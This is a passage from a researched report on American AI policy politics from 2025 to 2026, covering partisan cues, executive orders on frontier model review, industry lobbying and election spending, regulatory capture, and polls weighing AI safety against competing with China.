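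Republicans also used Europe and global government as arguments against regulating AI. Michael Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to put AI under centralised control. That month, Ted Cruz released a framework that combined lighter federal rules with sections on stopping government censorship and countering foreign regulation. He also introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. In an article supporting the bill, he warned that Chinese leadership risked "a global order where freedom is eclipsed by state-run surveillance and coercion".

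Kraus points out that several ways of competing with China add rules, such as a bill by Tom Cotton that would require advanced chips to report their location. Kraus also doubts Cruz's account of Europe, because most major European technology laws came after American companies became dominant.

The bundling had some basis. Biden's order combined safety reporting with a commitment to racial equity, Colorado's AI law was about discrimination, and European regulators had fined American companies heavily. But none of this is a reason to object to a developer reporting that its model failed a safety test.

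### Safety advocates as partisans

Some Republicans also attacked those calling for AI rules. In November 2024 Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether European organisations had broken foreign-agent law by trying to influence American AI policy, and he named the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" based on "fear-mongering", and of using Democratic states to bring in "Woke AI". In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

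The critics had some basis for their claims, since Anthropic had hired former Biden officials and a major Democratic donor had paid for much of the research on AI safety. The charge of regulatory capture also deserves an answer whichever party the company favours, because compliance is hardest for small competitors.

Partisanship explained the warnings about AI less well in September 2026. Trump attributed the latest ones to "negative forces", but Basu (2026) noted in *Washington's AI paralysis* that they came from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Musk had been the largest donor to Trump's 2024 campaign.

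### The order Trump would not sign

Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a party leader's signal to supporters about which position their side holds. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how strong Trump's cues were. They told some people that Trump supported the liberal position on an issue such as the minimum wage, and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they were told he held. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics.

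Most people, including most members of Congress, had no settled position on frontier AI for Trump to overcome. He gave his clearest cue on 21 May 2026.

Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about it. According to the accounting firm EY, several developers signed voluntary agreements on 5 May to let the government test their models before release. Officials then drafted an executive order that would make such reviews routine.

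Trump called off the signing of the AI executive order a few hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he wouldn't do anything to hinder that (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

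Twelve days later he signed a revised version without a ceremony.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Draft that Trump rejected, May 2026 | Order that Trump signed, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind developers? | Yes, to report | No | No |
| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those the government designates | Those above a hacking-ability threshold, which the National Security Agency applies |
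| What does the government get? | Safety test results | Up to 90 days' early access | Up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners |
| Can it block a release? | No | No | No |

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist and former counsel to Vance, called the final text a "minor win" for Sacks and the industry and otherwise much the same as the earlier drafts. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) emphasised instead that the administration wanted to review models at all. Both readings are fair. Trump had moved towards oversight since January 2025, while telling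 the public that oversight endangered the lead over China.

The China argument was a weak objection to the May draft. No company would have had to take part, and releasing a model later would not necessarily have delayed work on the next one. The better objection was that a voluntary system might later become mandatory, which Cooksey reported the industry still feared.

The industry soon had some reason for its fear. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued the export directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models worldwide. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In early August the administration announced that it had finished the voluntary framework but didn't publish the contents (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Officials also circulated a draft order that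 summer to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it made no progress, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### Why Democrats moved the other way

A president's stance also affects opinion in the other party. Stephen Nicholson tested endorsements from Barack Obama, John McCain and George W. Bush in experiments, and reported in 2012 that opponents moved away from a leader's position more reliably than supporters moved towards it. If that holds for AI, Trump's hostility to safety rules should have made Democrats more supportive of them.

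The timing in September 2026 is consistent with Democrats reacting to Trump. In a post, Trump called the industry's warnings a "HOAX" (Zapler, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, 2026). The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for "decisive congressional action immediately" (NPR, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026), and Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. But Democrats were also reacting to the warnings themselves, which were alarming enough on their own to explain the urgency.

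A clearer sign of party strategy came in June, when a group of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft on the day of its release, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu told Roll Call that the group would have its own framework ready by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year". A party that expects to win a majority has less reason to compromise before the election. The group also had substantive objections. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, opposed the draft because it would override state laws.

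Opposition to Trump sometimes leads Democrats to criticize restrictions on AI. After the Commerce Department's moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, five Democratic senators complained in a letter that the government was restricting American models without clear rules. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wrote the letter, and Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner signed it. They warned that customers who couldn't rely on American models would turn to Chinese ones, and Gillibrand called the policy a disaster that was "pushing the world to Chinese alternatives".

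Here Democrats used the China argument against a Republican administration's controls. The senators wanted predictable rules rather than no rules, a position close to Schumer's in 2023. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that the senators had missed the main attraction of Chinese models, which is that they are cheap and easy to adapt. He agreed that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" made things worse.

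The two sides sometimes converged. In June Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Within days Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he would discuss government stakes with the companies.

### Republicans who disagree

Hawley's position has hardly changed since 2023. His September 2025 bill with Blumenthal would require federal evaluation before deployment. A year later he was also investigating what Basu calls AI's "existential risk". He is as hawkish on China as anyone in the Senate, so indifference to the race is unlikely to explain his support for testing.

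Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, is another China hawk, but his position on AI is closer to Sanders's than to Sacks's. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

Other Republicans object to Washington taking power from the states. In July 2025, Marsha Blackburn led the effort to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, and the Senate agreed, 99 to 1. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had written to congressional leaders opposing the moratorium. That December, Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed new AI protections for his state while Trump was trying to discourage such laws. Most of these Republicans wanted to protect children, musicians or consumers, and had said much less about frontier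 safety.

The Heritage Foundation warned about a "safety" mindset, but it also published a conservative case for AI rules. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, argued that the country whose people use AI will win the race, and that China can order its people to adopt it while Americans need to trust it first. Dorsey therefore wanted Congress to pass federal standards before it overrode any state laws.

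The argument about adoption is good, but Dorsey's main evidence doesn't quite support it. Surveys found that 83% of people in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. If so many Chinese people already like AI, their government hardly needs to compel them to use it. The surveys show that the United States has a problem with trust, but not that regulation would solve it.

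The most powerful Republican on this side is John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader. Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced an AI accountability bill in November 2023. In September 2026 they were still working together, on a plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

### Where the line runs

Votes in Congress show little sign of a party divide. The House passed the Take It Down Act, a law against sexual deepfakes, by 409 to 2 in April 2025. In January 2026, Kraus called it the only major AI bill Congress had passed since ChatGPT's release. The vote on the moratorium was just as lopsided. However, leaders rarely hold votes that would split their own party, so these numbers probably make Congress look more united than it is.

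Sponsorship is a little more informative, because members choose whom to work with. Several of the main proposals on frontier safety had a sponsor from each party: Hawley and Blumenthal, Thune and Klobuchar, Lieu and Moran, Obernolte and Trahan. But a single Republican sponsor doesn't show what the rest of the party thinks, and Kraus counted only six Republican senators who had set out any framework for AI policy.

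| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Main division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the United States stay ahead of China? | Yes | Mostly yes | Hardly any |
| Should developers have to test frontier models or report risks? | Thune and Hawley for; Trump and Sacks against | Mostly for | The White House and its allies against members of both parties |
| Should federal law override state AI laws? | Trump, Cruz and House leaders for; many governors against | Mostly against; Trahan for a three-year freeze | Closest to a party line |
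| Should the government pause frontier AI or ban superintelligence? | Mostly against; Bannon for a ban | Sanders and Casar for; others unconvinced | Within the Democratic Party |

The dispute over testing is mainly between the White House and a bipartisan group, and many Republicans have yet to take a side. The June order followed months of reported debate within the administration between officials who worried about cyberattacks and others who wanted to avoid burdens on industry, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

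Trump's view nevertheless works as the party's position because his allies can block bills at important points in Congress. Speaker Johnson, who repeated Sacks's case against regulation in September, decided what reached the House floor. Cruz's committee had jurisdiction over about 37% of the Senate's AI bills, more than twice the share of any other committee.

Party positions on other issues have taken much longer to settle. Greg Adams found in 1997 that Democrats and Republicans in Congress had moved apart on abortion over about two decades, and that voters had followed their leaders. On AI, some Republicans still broke with Trump during the campaign. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said in September 2026 that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan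 Caucus* (2026) reported that members of both parties formed a new AI caucus after the election.

Basu expected the deadlock to last until early 2029 whichever party controlled Congress, because Trump could veto any serious law. But a position that depends so heavily on one person can change quickly. Trump ordered a voluntary review twelve days after rejecting one, and Barber and Pope's experiment suggests that many Republican voters would follow him if he went further.

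## Industry lobbying and election spending

Large technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation years before ChatGPT, when they feared antitrust law. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Facebook's handling of personal data, and a photographer captured his notes. If a senator proposed breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that American technology companies were a "key asset" and that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". A year later his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, told CNBC that Americans also worried about the power of Chinese companies, which would not be broken up.

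### The antitrust bills

Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta, also paid others to spread the message. In late 2019 it founded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, with a single donation of $4 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook secretly funded campaign to kill anti-Big Tech legislation*. The group's first advertisement, in August 2020, praised technology for keeping Americans connected and didn't mention any law, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*.

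The ads became more pointed once Congress was considering antitrust bills. Some warned that regulation might have "unintended consequences", including giving China a technological edge, the Washington Post reported in *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a war against regulation* (2022). David Cicilline, the Rhode Island Democrat who led the House effort, saw the ads "online all the time". Campaign for Accountability's *How Facebook-Funded American Edge Project Spends its Millions* (2022) described the strategy as a mix of small businesses and "anti-China fearmongering".

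The main Senate bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products. The Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022, but Chuck Schumer never brought it to the floor, and it expired a year later. In September 2021, twelve former national security officials had asked House leaders to hold off on similar bills to avoid ceding ground to China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to large technology companies or to organisations those companies funded.

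It is hard to say how much the China argument contributed to the defeat. Several Democratic senators feared that the bill would make it harder for platforms to remove harmful posts, and it was doubtful that it had 60 votes. The China argument was easy to reuse because it hardly depends on what a law does. Between February and June 2024, the American Edge Project spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads against AI regulation, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. One of the ads' two recurring claims was that China would overtake the United States.

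The Responsible Statecraft opinion article *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* puts Meta's spending on the group at more than $85 million. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said policymakers he met in Washington would start out in favour of AI regulation and move to "we need to beat the Chinese" once he brought up China. Andreessen has reason to exaggerate how persuasive he is, but experienced lobbyists probably wouldn't keep using an argument that failed.

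Meta was in an awkward position to make the China argument. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama, a model that Meta let anyone download.

### What AI companies asked for

At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards. His proposal was close to the "FDA for AI" that David Sacks later warned against.

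OpenAI's support for regulation had weakened before Trump returned to office. In July 2024 Altman wrote in the Washington Post that either a democratic or an authoritarian vision would shape AI, with no third option. The next month OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the bill would drive engineers out of the state and that the federal government should handle national security risks.

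In its proposals for the AI Action Plan, sent to the White House on 13 March 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed American state laws among China's strategic advantages. It argued that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government instead. Companies that joined would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, as well as classified intelligence about threats and an easier path to government contracts.

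OpenAI named only one state bill on frontier models, SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed six months earlier. It also complained of 781 AI bills in state legislatures, most of which did not become law that year. Its argument about enforcement is stronger, because a Chinese developer that offers its model as a free download can probably ignore a Californian reporting duty. But how much this helps China depends on how much the duty slows American companies, and reporting rules seem to delay their progress by only a few days.

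OpenAI applied the same reasoning to copyright. It called its right to train on copyrighted work "a matter of national security", in a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025). It wrote that without that right, "the race for AI is effectively over". The New York Times was suing OpenAI at the time for training on its articles. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before anyone had heard of it.

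In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote that year that he had watched AI leaders such as Altman embrace regulation and then shirk it after Trump took office. Axios reported that Murphy called the China argument a "fraud" by companies that wanted to make a profit. The timing fits his suspicion, but stronger Chinese competition could also have changed the companies' minds, since DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, before both events, so neither explains that opposition.

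Worries about China appeared in nearly all the submissions to the White House, according to Just Security. But Meyer (2025) compared the submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft for Fortune and found that the companies disagreed about regulation and how to thwart China.

| Company | Before January 2025 | From January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal licensing (2023), then opposition to SB 1047 (2024) | A voluntary federal scheme, relief from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work |
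| Microsoft | Licensing of the most capable models (2023) | Fewer limits on exporting AI chips to friendly countries, which might otherwise turn to China |
| Meta | Freedom to release models for download; opposition to SB 1047 | The same freedom, with DeepSeek as a new reason |
| Anthropic | Testing and control of the chip supply (2023); a weaker SB 1047, then cautious support for it (2024) | Government testing, stricter chip controls, support for SB 53 |

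Each company believed that beating China required a policy that also suited its business. Microsoft rents out data centres around the world. Meta wanted developers everywhere to build on its models. Anthropic changed its requests the least, but chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and it buys chips rather than selling them. Nvidia sells chips, so it loses money if AI developers slow down or if Washington closes the Chinese market. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race", and complained about the prospect of fifty new sets of state rules.

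### The election money of 2026

In August 2025, a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. This type of political committee may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The group supports light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

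Leading the Future (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that it raised $25.2 million and spent $13.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, and had $51.1 million left at the end of March. Estimates of its total fundraising range from $80.8 million in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* to $125 million in Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). Leading the Future passes much of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republicans.

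The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. By Koltai's figures, the nonprofit gave about $24 million to three super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money not be spent on elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own. Outsiders can't easily check whether the nonprofit followed Anthropic's condition. Even if it did, using the gift for other work would leave more of its remaining money for campaigns.

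AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, which was only part of the industry's political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides, some of which went to groups that don't disclose their donors. Meta also funded its own committees in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

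The two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and used his victory speech to rebuke both AI companies, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune. Leading the Future had defeated its target, but the winner did not share its views either. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

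After that, the network became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The table shows some of the contested races, with figures from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

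| Race | Leading the Future | Public First and other supporters of regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout, from the Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
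| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own network had backed losing Republicans in Florida and Alabama. Half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans in a good year for Democrats, so its losses are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation.

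Win rates are even less informative. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Tomorrow Together, an opposing committee, won all six races in which it backed supporters of AI regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, called this striking but thought it unclear how much AI had affected the congressional results.

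### What the advertisements were about

Voters who saw these groups' advertisements often could not tell that AI companies cared about the race. Koltai reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many ads did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI-linked super PACs had spent $2.8 million on seven Texas candidates by April, also with ads that did not mention AI.

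Election ads that don't mention AI also leave out the warning that China will win the AI race. The ads were generally silent about regulation, but one exception came from Kansas, where a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". White describes the ad as presenting Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez as the threat. It supported Republican senator Roger Marshall, who lost his seat.

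Leading the Future's allies used the China argument outside the candidates' races. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, first paid lifestyle influencers to praise American innovation, then switched to messages about China. WIRED reported in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* that marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. A staff member at one agency said the client wanted "a push to mention China and America and why beating China is so important". Some creators refused because they disliked the focus on China, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

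Democrats, by contrast, talked about the industry openly. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found messages about technology companies in paid advertising for 136 federal and gubernatorial races, compared with two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and used a broad definition, so the number is probably too high. The ads mostly linked the industry to the cost of living, data centres and corruption, and only some warned about AI itself. Annie Andrews, who won her race in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

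The industry's strategists seem to have decided that the China argument worked better on officials than on voters, who had more immediate complaints about data centres and jobs. Some companies then softened the argument in Washington too. By September 2026 OpenAI wanted a federal safety law and Altman had endorsed a slowdown. In October he said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still supported candidates who wanted light rules.

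### Self-interest and regulatory capture

An argument can be correct even if the company making it profits from it. Government testers in the United States and Britain, who don't sell models, found a lead of only a few months, so premise 2 of the disarmament argument does not depend on the companies' word. Developers also know better than most legislators what a rule would cost them.

Self-interest makes AI companies' warnings about China weaker evidence. If OpenAI would have opposed state laws whether or not they helped China, its warning gives Congress very little information. A position deserves more weight when it costs the company money, as when Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025 and expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Even then, a company may have other motives, such as pleasing the government or its own staff. Safety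 groups have interests too, since they depend on donors who consider AI very dangerous, some of whom own shares in Anthropic.

Critics accuse companies that ask for regulation of seeking regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One way to do this is through fixed costs, which take a larger share of revenue from smaller competitors. A licence that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a company that brings in $10 billion, but 25% from a start-up that brings in $20 million.

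In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen compared the AI executives who wanted regulation to bootleggers, who supported Prohibition because it got rid of their legal competitors. He also argued that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win. His firm invests in start-ups that licensing would burden, so he too had a financial interest.

The charge fits Altman's 2023 licensing proposal well but fits SB 53 badly, because that law puts its main duties on large companies and spares small ones. SB 53 could still help one large company against another. Anthropic already had staff who wrote safety frameworks, so a legal duty to publish one would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Molly White told Michigan Public that the fight between the super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic.

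Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. OpenAI's 2025 plan would have given companies legal protection, government intelligence and easier access to contracts in return for voluntary cooperation. These are the kind of privileges Stigler described, and OpenAI justified them as a way to beat China.

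## What voters say when safety is set against beating China

Most Americans want rules for AI, and most also want the United States to lead China in it. According to the disarmament argument, they must choose between the two. When pollsters forced that choice, the results ranged from four to one in favour of caution to an even split, and much of that spread seems to come from the wording of the questions.

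### Questions that leave China out

On 24–28 September 2026, about two weeks after the company heads called for a slowdown, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Majorities in both parties said "too fast", but the share was much larger among Democrats (76%) than among Republicans (54%). The question was about the pace and not what to do about it, so someone who finds AI's progress alarming but expects the government to make things worse would also say "too fast".

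The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 65% of 1,330 adults thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, while 8% said "too much" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The "too little" share was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. When the center surveyed mostly the same people again in June and July, the share was 68% overall, 80% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans. The overall rise was within the margin of error.

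Those respondents may have had very different laws in mind. Of the 13 areas of life the two surveys covered, people were most pessimistic about AI's effect on privacy and on children's safety online, which have little to do with frontier AI. The 65% is therefore a poor measure of support for licensing, or even for testing. Gallup's 2025 survey was more specific. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it.

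Gallup also asked people to choose between safety and speed, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. The polling firm Change Research offered voters a similar choice in March 2025, and its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports a narrower split, with 62% choosing safety and 20% choosing speed. The wording may explain much of the gap, since Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which sounds like leaving things as they are, whereas Change Research asked about "strict" ones.

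Two polls in 2026 used shorter questions about this choice. In May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should give priority to protecting the public or promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September, found that 76% put safety first and 12% put innovation first.

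### Questions that name China

In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters whether the top priority of American AI policy should be "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". Careful development won by 80% to 19%. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found majorities for caution in every group, though Republicans, men and voters aged 65 and over were more likely than others to choose rapid advancement.

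This result is weaker evidence against the disarmament argument than it appears, because the careful option doesn't mention China catching up. A voter could choose it believing that a careful United States would stay ahead anyway, which is probably true for reporting rules like California's.

In April 2026, Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters about regulating AI when doing so might mean giving up the United States' lead to China. A majority still wanted stricter rules, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even with that risk, though they were less supportive than Democrats or independents.

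The following month, Politico posed a starker choice by naming a downside of each option. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that 54% of Trump voters outside the MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement preferred safe, well-regulated AI even if China developed it faster. MAGA voters were evenly split, with 42% choosing that option and 42% preferring to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards.

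Among all Trump voters in the poll, about three in four wanted either strict AI regulation or broad principles, and 13% wanted the government to leave AI to the market. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Americans wanted something moderate and "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down".

The even split among all respondents comes from a September Politico poll quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). In the poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. The two answers can be consistent, because a "real possibility" might mean 1% or 50%, and people who fear AI may fear Chinese AI more. Politico also asked about a slowdown, not a testing rule.

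In an older poll, support for caution varied with the options offered. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, surveyed 1,040 Americans in June 2024. Time reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the institute had described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. When a second question offered a choice between outpacing China and using the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, 50% chose the restrictive option and 23% chose racing.

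The table compares the wordings. In each pair of numbers, the first is the percentage for caution and the second is the percentage for speed. A single number is the percentage for caution.

| Poll | Option for caution | Option for speed | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China not named** | | | | | |
| Change Research, March 2025 | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if AI risk rises | 62–20 | Strongest support | Majority for strict rules |
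| Vigers and Lall, on Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80–9 | 88 | 79 |
| Balara, on Fox News, May 2026 | Protect public interests | Promote innovation | 80–19 | 83 | 77 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety | Innovation | 76–12 | 80–10 | 73–18 |
| **China named** | | | | | |
| Time, on the AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI | Build it as fast as possible to outpace China | 50–23 | – | – |
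| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to address risks within the United States | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and others | 80–19 | Majority for caution | Smaller majority for caution |
| Swartz, on Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Less regulation, to protect the lead | Majority for rules | More support than Republicans | More for rules than against |
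| Politico, May 2026 | Safe, well-regulated AI, even if China develops faster | AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | – | – | MAGA Trump voters 42–42; other Trump voters 54 |
| Goddard, on Politico, September 2026 | Slow down, even if the country may fall behind | Don't slow down | Split | – | Trump voters put more weight on the lead |

Groups with an interest in the results paid for some of this polling. The AI Policy Institute and the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors and writers, both got results that supported their campaigns. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported the coalition's poll in March. Gallup's finding that voters preferred rules to speed by 80% to 9% is more persuasive because its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious interest in that result. The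 former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded the project to strengthen the United States against rivals such as China.

### How far China moves the answers

None of these pollsters reports randomly splitting a sample and asking one half a question that mentions China and the other half the same question without the mention. Any estimate of how mentioning China changes the answers therefore has to compare questions that also differ in other ways.

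America's New Majority Project, a polling operation associated with the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked the same Americans twice about rapid AI development. At first, 66% supported limits on it and 19% supported letting it go ahead. After the project had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50% and support for letting it go ahead rose to 33%. The project's summary gives no date or sample size. People who hear a warning before answering the same question again may guess which answer the pollster wants, which would exaggerate the shift.

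| Comparison | Caution without China | Caution with China | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters, Fox News, May 2026 and December 2025 | 80% | 80% | None |
| All voters, Change Research, March 2025 and April 2026 | 62% | Over 50% | A fall of less than 12 points |
| All respondents, America's New Majority Project, before and after the warning | 66% | 50% | A fall of 16 points |
| Republicans in the Fox News poll and Trump voters in Politico's, May 2026 | 77% | 42% (MAGA) and 54% (others) | A fall of 23 to 35 points |

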